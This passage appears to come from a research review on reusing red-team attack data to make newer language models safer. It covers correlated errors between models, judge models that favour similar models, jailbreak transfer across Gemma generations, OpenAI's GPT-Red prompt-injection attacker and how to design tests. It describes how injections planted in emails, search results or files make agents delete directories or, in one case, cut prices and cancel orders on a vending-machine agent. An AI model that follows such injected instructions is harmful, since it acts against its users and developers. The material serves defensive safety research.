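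The last row sums the separate effects of each model's accuracy and the extra effect when both are accurate. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than having the same developer. A team that picks a judge from another company may therefore remove only a small part of the similarity, especially if both models are among the best available. On Hugging Face, developer and architecture together mattered more than accuracy.

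Some models are also similar in ways that public information does not reveal. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that one model derives from the other.

The comparison with random picking makes the average rates look more surprising than they are, because some wrong answers in an exam are more tempting than others. If two unrelated models chose among three wrong answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they would agree 54% of the time, not far below the 60% on HELM. The difference in how tempting the answers are would explain the agreement without any special link between the models, but when every model picks the same wrong answer, they still share a failure.

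Accurate models also agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure, CAPA, that corrects for this. It compares the agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

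To calculate the observed agreement, the researchers use the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the models give to each option $o$ of each question $x$ in the dataset $D$:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_o p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x).$$

The expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{K_x - 1},$$

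where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and $K_x$ is the number of options. The two terms cover chance agreement on right answers and on wrong ones. If both models average 0.8 on questions with four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.64 + 0.04/3$, or about 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives a $\kappa_p$ of about 0.28. Models that agree no more than chance predicts get 0, and 1 is the maximum.

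Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both sets of questions tested. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but both studies used answers from the Hugging Face leaderboard, so they do not confirm each other independently.

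Tieman and Markou's September 2026 study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, covers newer models. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. They compared every answer from one model with every answer from another, and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. Kim and colleagues counted only cases in which both were wrong, so the two studies' rates are not comparable. Suppose that, in 100 comparisons, both models are right in 60, only one is wrong in 20, and both are wrong in 20, with the same wrong answer in 12. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 12 out of 20, or 60%, while Tieman and Markou's gives 12 out of 40, or 30%.

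On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, four pairs of models chosen to illustrate the range had shared-error rates from 46.5% down to 2.1%. Some pairs of current models therefore share a large part of their errors on the same test, while others share almost none.

Tieman and Markou also corrected for wrong answers that many models choose. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide. This is fairer than assuming that models choose wrong answers at random. But if nearly every model gives the same wrong answer, the expected agreement rises, and sharing that answer adds little to a pair's corrected score. The score is therefore better at finding pairs that are unusually alike than at finding mistakes common to all models.

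The researchers then tried to predict the corrected score from ordinary text. They collected each model's responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two responses compressed together than separately, since shared patterns make a combined file smaller. After removing similarity explained by the mix of characters, they found that pairs with less similar text tended to share fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.34 on GPQA-Diamond and averaged −0.22 across the ten benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. A developer could use this test to look for an attacker or judge unlike the successor before collecting any attacks. But a correlation of −0.34 explains only about 12% of the remaining variation in ranks, which is too little to certify that a particular pair is independent.

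High correlations between models' errors can also be misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Because the outcome is the same for all three models, their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated. If two forecasters tossed separate coins to choose between 20% and 80% for each event, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.74. The models did better than coin tosses, but the 0.77 does not establish how much of their reasoning they share.

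### Judges and labellers that resemble the model

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and graded the others against its answers. Less accurate models got scores that were too high, because the judge accepted their wrong answers wherever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own developer or family. More accurate models got scores that were too low, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

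Goel and colleagues tested a more realistic arrangement, in which nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as correct or incorrect without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher ratings to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

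This bias extended to similar models from different families, so excluding a judge's own family does not fully remove it. A safety judge could similarly accept a harmful response that it would have given itself. It may not do so as often, because many safety judges work from a written definition of harm or learned from examples that people had labelled, whereas the judges in this experiment had only their own knowledge of the subject.

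Labels from a similar model are also less useful for training. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned three larger models on labels from four smaller ones that had already been trained on the same 15 language tasks. On average, the larger models started at 75.1% accuracy, 4.1 points below the smaller ones, and gained 7.4 points, enough to overtake them.

The gains were larger when teacher and student had made different mistakes before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, so much of the raw correlation came from more accurate teachers. The rest suggests that a student learns more from a teacher that has different knowledge.

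A further comparison supports this. The researchers also trained each student on correct labels. On the test questions that this version got wrong but the teacher got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels answered 42.2% correctly. It had evidently picked up something from the teacher that training on correct labels had not brought out.

Using a dissimilar model as the judge is compatible with the finding that safety training often works best with the successor's own responses. The successor can write the responses, which keeps them close to its usual style, while the dissimilar model decides which of them are safe. If the judge shares the successor's blind spot, the successor's worst responses may pass the filter and become training examples.

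Shared wrong answers are only indirect evidence of shared safety failures. A model usually gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, but a model that gives a harmful response may have the relevant knowledge and fail to withhold it. Whether it withholds that knowledge depends heavily on safety training and on a policy that each developer sets separately, so models could share fewer safety failures than mistakes in science. They could share more if their developers train on the same public attack datasets, because that training would protect the models against the same attacks and leave the same gaps.

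### Attacks on four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) is one of the few studies that directly measure shared safety failures. Mitra attacked four generations of Google's Gemma models with an automated search that keeps the best attack it finds in each of many categories. After three runs of the search on each model, Mitra tried the attacks found on each generation against the others. An attack counted as successful if an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the response harmful and not a refusal.

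The table gives percentages for three of the models. The plain requests are the 400 unmodified harmful requests from which the searches started. The ranges cover attacks from the different source generations.

| Model tested | Plain requests: harmful response | Attacks found on the model itself: harmful response | Attacks found on other generations: harmful response | Attacks found on other generations: not refused |
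|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters) | 5.2 | 21.3 | 4.7–7.9 | 49–52 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 11.3 | 33.7 | 4.5–6.7 | 44–46 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 4.6 | 12.3 | 1.4–2.8 | 14–18 |

Gemma 3 did not refuse 44–46% of the attacks found on other generations, and Gemma 4 did not refuse 14–18%. An earlier version of the study reported these figures as success rates. However, the judge rated most of the non-refusals harmless, and the rates of harmful responses were 4.5–6.7% for Gemma 3 and 1.4–2.8% for Gemma 4.

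The better measure for reuse depends on the successor model's policy. If the policy requires the model to refuse every harmful request, a cooperative response is a failure even when it is harmless, and nearly half of the borrowed prompts exposed a failure in Gemma 3. If the aim is to prevent harmful content, very few of the prompts exposed one.

By the stricter definition, the overlap between generations was small. Of the attacks collected on Gemma 3, 33.7% drew harmful responses from Gemma 3 and 2.4% from Gemma 4. Even if every attack that worked on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3, at most about 7% of Gemma 3's known failures carried over.

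Attacks selected on another generation drew fewer harmful responses from Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 than the plain requests did. Changes that worked on one model may have obscured the request for another, which would also explain why so many responses were neither refusals nor harmful. The comparison is rough because the attacks in each collection were distributed differently across categories of harm than the plain requests were. Still, the plain requests resemble the random sample in Tomanek's definition of reusability, and by that standard the reused attacks were no better at exposing failures. Mitra did not train any model on the attacks, so they might still have been useful for safety fine-tuning.

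The generations also failed on different subjects. Attacks about cybercrime succeeded 70.4% of the time when developed on Gemma 1, 83.3% on Gemma 3, and only 1.9% on Gemma 4. For misinformation, the rates were 7.4%, 79.6% and 52.8%. A developer who kept only Gemma 1's successful attacks would have had many examples about cybercrime but few about misinformation, the subject on which Gemma 4 needed more training.

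Even the failures that carried over depended on which generation the attacks came from. Mitra compared the categories in which attacks from each of the other three generations succeeded against Gemma 3. For any two generations, the overlap (categories in both sets divided by categories in at least one) was between 0.20 and 0.35. Two sets of ten that share four, for example, have an overlap of 0.25. Each generation's attacks revealed some weaknesses of Gemma 3 that another generation's did not.

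Some of this variation may be due to chance. Three searches of Gemma 2 using the same method had success rates of 11.1%, 80.6% and 50.0% for cybercrime. With three searches per model, no difference between generations can reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models also grew with each generation, and the last two handle images as well as text, so the study cannot separate the effect of newer safety training from the effects of size and design.

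Evidence from other model families is mixed. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open models and found that attacks transferred more predictably between models with similar internal representations. Meade, Patel and Reddy found poor and inconsistent transfer among 13 open models, even within a family, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

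The Gemma results cannot rule out failures that all four generations share, because every search started from the same 400 requests and used the same judge. A harmful subject missing from those requests would be missing from all the collections. Mitra checked the judge by re-evaluating 52 responses with a larger Llama model, which agreed with 34 of the smaller model's 46 verdicts of "harmful". The smaller judge had scored these responses highly, so the check was suited to finding false alarms but could reveal very little about harmful responses that judge had missed. A second judge from the same family might also have missed them.

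## Collecting and testing data meant for several models

Each of Mitra's attack collections exposed weaknesses of Gemma 3 that another missed, so a dataset meant for several models should probably come from attacks on several models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained against many defender models at once, with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors to train every production model since GPT-5.2.

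### One attacker and many defenders

GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a model act against the wishes of its developer or user. An injection is direct if it is part of the user's message, and indirect if it is hidden in something the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a file.

At each step of training, the system picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to delete a directory. The attacker can write in only one place, for example a single search result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task. Reinforcement learning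 updates both models, so an attack that works now may soon stop working.

Active Attacks also hardened its target during the search, but used only one target. In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

An invented example shows why more defenders help. Suppose each of three defenders has its own weakness, and the attack that exploits it works 90% of the time on that defender and 10% of the time on each of the other two. An attacker that always uses the same attack succeeds in $(90+10+10)/3 \approx 37\%$ of cases, while one that first probes the defender and then picks the matching attack succeeds in 90%. If the first defender were the only one, an attacker could reach 90% with a single attack and would have no reason to learn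 the other two.

The choice of defenders also matters, because the attacker could still settle on a single attack if it worked 95% of the time on all three. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found it especially useful to include defenders that were highly robust to different types of attack.

In another experiment, the team trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders and then tried the attacks found on each one against the other eight. Many of the attacks did not transfer well. The attacker had learned to adapt to the model it was attacking, which made its stored attacks more specific to particular models.

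With acquisition models $A_1$ to $A_n$, the failures of the successor that a dataset can expose are at most

$$F_S \cap (F_{A_1} \cup \dots \cup F_{A_n}) \cap W \cap J.$$

Adding defenders enlarges the part in brackets but does not remove the limits set by what the attacker would write ($W$) and what the judge recognises ($J$). GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's own models, so it could still miss a kind of attack that the whole family misses. The judge is less of a problem in many of the direct-injection tasks, where a program can check, for example, whether the defender revealed a secret number.

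### Reusing the attacker or its attacks

A developer with access to the attacker can run it on each new model, which removes the acquisition models from the formula and leaves $F_S \cap W \cap J$. A developer who has only the stored attacks is still limited to failures that the acquisition models had.

GPT-Red seems to transfer well to new situations. In scenarios from a 2025 contest that were not part of its training, it found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for the human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. After practising in a simulation, it also got a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut an item's price to 50 cents, offer an expensive new product for the same price and cancel another customer's order.

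The stored attacks held up less well on newer models. When the team replayed attacks from the training run on other GPT models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. This doesn't show how useful the attacks would be for training, because the team did not compare training the same successor model on stored attacks with training it on fresh ones.

The closest experiment trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model with no special training, the same model with the ability to test its drafts, and an attacker trained alongside the defender. The defender became robust fastest against the third attacker and ended up most robust on held-out tests. This favours attackers that improve along with the defender, but even the untrained attacker could write new prompts, so none of the three was equivalent to a fixed dataset.

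### One model, several failure rates

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested the model in several ways. The figure for GPT-Red's direct injections comes from Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), and the others follow from the paper's results.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | 0% |
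| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in a copy of the contest | Under 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and domains | 11% to just under 50% |

The first and third rows use the same kind of scenario. No human attack from 2025 worked on GPT-5.6, but an attacker that could adapt to the model still found attacks that worked. A developer who tested only with the 2025 attacks would have concluded that the problem was solved.

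For the deliberately hard test in the last row, the researchers measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red worked on a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with files and other tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case, so training on weaker attacks seems to have given it some protection against stronger ones.

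None of these results isolates the effect of GPT-Red, because OpenAI did not publish results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. On attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, robustness rose from 5.2% with GPT-5.1 to 95.9% with GPT-5.6, but the two models differ in many other ways. The same problem affects the claim that GPT-5.6 had one-sixth as many failures on a direct-injection benchmark as its predecessor, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5.

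All of these results come from the developer. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, and the paper includes only examples of its attacks, so outside researchers cannot test whether the attacks would help a model from another company. Help Net Security repeats OpenAI's statement that over-refusal did not change. The paper lists over-refusal among the team's measurements but gives no figure. Rewarding defenders for finishing their original task does discourage them from refusing everything, though.

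### Rescoring stored prompts

Few developers have the resources to train their own GPT-Red. The rescoring described earlier, which Lee and colleagues used to adapt an attacker to new models, requires far fewer resources. They had stored each prompt with two scores, one for how harmful the target's responses were and one for how natural the prompt was, as measured by a reference language model. Only the first score depends on the target, so for a new target the team recomputed that score, kept the prompts that passed both thresholds, and retrained the attacker.

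The unchanged attacker had succeeded 85% of the time on the Gemma model it was trained against, 62% to 77% on three other Gemma models, and only 27% and 30% on two Llama models. Rescoring and retraining raised the rates on the new models. In a separate search against Llama 2 7B, the main stage took nearly 42 hours and retraining the attacker took about two. A new target requires repeating the retraining but not the main stage, though rescoring adds time because the new model has to answer the stored prompts.

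Some attacks need little adaptation to work on another model. Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 7B, and 65% of them drew harmful responses, about the same share as on Llama 2 itself. Llama 2 had been hard for several attack methods to break, so attacks that work on a well-defended model may transfer better, but one pair of models is not enough to establish this.

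Rescoring depends on what the first search happened to write. Suppose a search writes 100,000 prompts, and one kind of attack makes up 1 in 10,000 of the prompts the attacker would write without training. The first model always resists this kind, but the successor never does. If the attacker stays close to its starting behaviour for the first 5,000 prompts and then concentrates on what works, the expected number of these attacks in the store is 0.5, and the chance that there are none is

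$$0.9999^{5000} \approx 61\%.$$

If the store contains no such attacks, rescoring cannot add any. If it contains only one among several thousand other successful prompts, the retrained attacker will rarely write anything like it. A new search on the successor is just as unlikely to find such an attack at first, but once it does, the reward trains the attacker to write more of them.

A search for attack prompts can also leave nothing to store. Against Llama 2 7B, an attacker given extra reward for novelty found no prompts that passed the thresholds, while Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet attacker found 9,021. Collectors who expect to change models should therefore keep failed attempts as well as successful ones and prefer a search that tries many kinds of attack.

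### Test sets built against one model

Attacks found on one model also make a biased test for comparing others. Suppose models A, B and C each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. B is closely related to A and shares 80 of its errors, while C shares 40. If the test keeps only the 100 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0%, B scores 20% and C scores 60%, although they each score 90% on the full set.

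In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models and four datasets of questions about language and common sense. They used a method called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations, removes the questions that most of them answer correctly, and repeats this until few easy questions are left. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

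Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for every model. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. But the filtered tests were particularly hard for models that started from the same pretrained model as the filter. Almost all of these fell several places in the ranking, and none rose.

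The rankings also changed with the choice of filter when the researchers ignored these related models. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few questions can determine their order. The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human labellers had disagreed, and stronger filters increased their share. A safety test built from one model's failures could likewise contain many requests that people don't agree are harmful.

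Tests written by people showed signs of the same bias. On two rounds of a dataset written to fool RoBERTa, most models did no better than guessing, and RoBERTa did markedly worse than guessing. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to filter it. They suggest that filtering with several models together might reduce the bias against any one of them, but it would not solve the problem of disputed labels.

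When safety data is reused, attacks found on the acquisition model can therefore make related models look less safe, compared with other models, than they are. They can also make unrelated models look too safe, because the test leaves out weaknesses that only those models have. The transfer test for Active Attacks had this second problem.

A fairer test would be to run a new search on each successor, giving each the same number of attempts. OpenAI did something similar before releasing GPT-5.6. Its staff and external testers looked for gaps in the safeguards, and according to OpenAI's system card, automated searches for universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on many different requests) used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip. OpenAI planned to continue the automated searches after release.

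The judge that scores the test should also differ from the one that guided the collection, because a shared judge would miss the same harms both times. People should read a random sample of the responses that the new judge labels harmless. If they read 200 and find no harmful ones, the true share of harmful responses in that group is probably below about 1.5%.

### Choosing test prompts with known probabilities

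A new search shows how easily someone can break a model, but not how often the model fails on a defined set of requests. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to estimate that failure rate when checking each answer is expensive. The tester uses a model to pick the items most likely to reveal errors from a large pool, and records the probability of each choice. The LURE weights described earlier then correct the estimate.

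Suppose a pool contains 9,000 plain requests and 1,000 disguised ones. A model fails on 1% of the plain requests and 30% of the disguised ones, so its true failure rate across the pool is 3.9%. A team can check only 500 responses, so it randomly picks 200 of the plain requests and 300 of the disguised ones.

| | Plain | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the pool | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
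| Responses checked | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Expected failures found | 2 | 90 | 92 |
| Pool requests represented by each response | 45 | 3.33 | |
| Estimated failures in the pool | 90 | 300 | 390 |

The team would report a failure rate of 18.4% if it used no weights. The weighted estimate averages 3.9%, the true rate, and is about as precise as an estimate from 800 randomly chosen responses.

In theory, choosing items in proportion to their loss (the penalty for the model's error) is ideal. With a pool of $N$ items and a single draw, the weight is $1/(Nq_i)$, where $q_i$ is the probability of choosing item $i$. If $q_i = \ell_i/\sum_j \ell_j$, where $\ell_i$ is the item's loss, the weighted result is

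$$\frac{\ell_i}{N q_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ell_j,$$

which is exactly the average loss over the pool, whichever item comes up. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so the tester estimates them with a second model, the surrogate.

The surrogate should make different mistakes from the model being tested. In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues tested an image classifier trained on only 250 images. Choosing test images by the classifier's own uncertainty worked worse than choosing at random, because the classifier was often confident when it was wrong. The best surrogate was a random forest, a much simpler model. In tests with normal amounts of training data, active testing needed roughly a quarter to half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision.

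The researchers also gave every item a minimum chance of selection, which keeps the weights from becoming extremely large when the surrogate is wrong. A safety team should do the same, since a surrogate may assign a high probability of refusal to a request that the model actually answers.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* found that older Llama models could serve as surrogates, choosing good test items for the newer Gemma 3. A surrogate can choose the items on its own, so the larger model needs to answer only those. The paper also introduces a way to estimate the error of a single test run, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time. These experiments covered classification, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks where models write their answers.

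Active testing can't repair an ordinary red-team dataset, for the same reasons that weighting can't. It needs a broad pool of requests that existed before selection began. Even then, the estimate covers only the kinds of request in that pool.

### A test plan for two successors

Suppose a developer has 1,200 prompts that drew harmful responses from model A and wants to use them for two successors, one from A's family and one from another. The developer holds back 200 prompts for testing and trains on the other 1,000. Variations of the same trick should all go in the same set, or the test set will contain close copies of the training prompts.

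Before any training, both successors answer the 200 held-back prompts. This takes little effort and shows how many of the old attacks still work. The developer then trains each successor in the four versions described at the start. The random sample comes from a pool of harmful requests, and the successor's own prompts come from a new search with the original attacker and judge. Each successor writes its own refusals, and all versions also train on the same harmless requests. Three runs per version add up to 24 training runs, so the developer may want to begin with small models.

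After training, each version faces four tests:

1. A new search by the original attacker, scored by the original judge.
2. A new search by a different attacker and by people, scored by a different judge.
3. A weighted sample from a broad pool of harmful requests, also scored by the different judge.
4. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to measure over-refusal.

The next table shows three results the developer might get for either successor. All the figures are invented attack success rates in per cent. The second column is from before training, and the columns after it are from the first two tests after training.

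| Result | Held-back attacks before training | Original attacker and judge: borrowed prompts | Different attacker and judge: random sample | Different attacker and judge: borrowed prompts | Different attacker and judge: successor's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse works | 60 | 15 | 35 | 20 | 18 |
| The data are stale | 8 | 33 | 35 | 36 | 19 |
| There is a shared blind spot | 60 | 10 | 35 | 34 | 33 |

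In the first row, the borrowed prompts clearly beat the random sample, even against an unfamiliar attacker. If the weighted sample gives the same result and over-refusal is no higher than with the random sample, the developer can reuse the dataset for that successor. If the borrowed prompts cut successful attacks by 15 points but raised refusals of harmless requests by 20 points, the developer would have to decide whether the added protection justified the extra refusals.

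In the second row, the successor has weaknesses that model A's data don't cover. Few old attacks still work, and the borrowed prompts do no better than random ones, but prompts from a new search do better. A low success rate for old attacks before training is not enough to show such weaknesses, because the successor may be safe, so the new searches have to find other failures.

In the third row, the borrowed prompts seem to work very well until the attacker and judge change. The successor's own prompts do no better, because they came from the same attacker and judge. The developer can check this explanation by trying the newly discovered attacks on model A. If they work there too, the original search missed weaknesses it could have found. If A resists them, the original search could not have collected them from A, and the gap comes at least partly from the choice of acquisition model.

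The developer can then use the new judge to score the stored responses from the original search. If it finds harmful responses of the missing kind that the old judge had marked as safe, the old judge caused the gap, and relabelling may recover some useful prompts. If the store contains no prompts of that kind, the attacker never wrote them, and collecting them requires a different attacker.

Testing two successors makes the results easier to interpret. If reuse works for the model from A's family but the data are stale for the other, the developer can keep the dataset for the first and run a new search only on the second. If both show the third pattern, the attacker or judge is the more likely cause, because the two successors have less in common with each other than with models in their own families.

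The tests also need enough attack attempts. With 400 independent attempts per version, the margin of error for the difference between 35% and 20% is about 6 points, so the tests can detect a gap of 15 points but not one of 3. Training runs can differ by more than that, as they did in the GFlowNet results on the larger Qwen models, so the developer should also check that the gap appears in all three runs.
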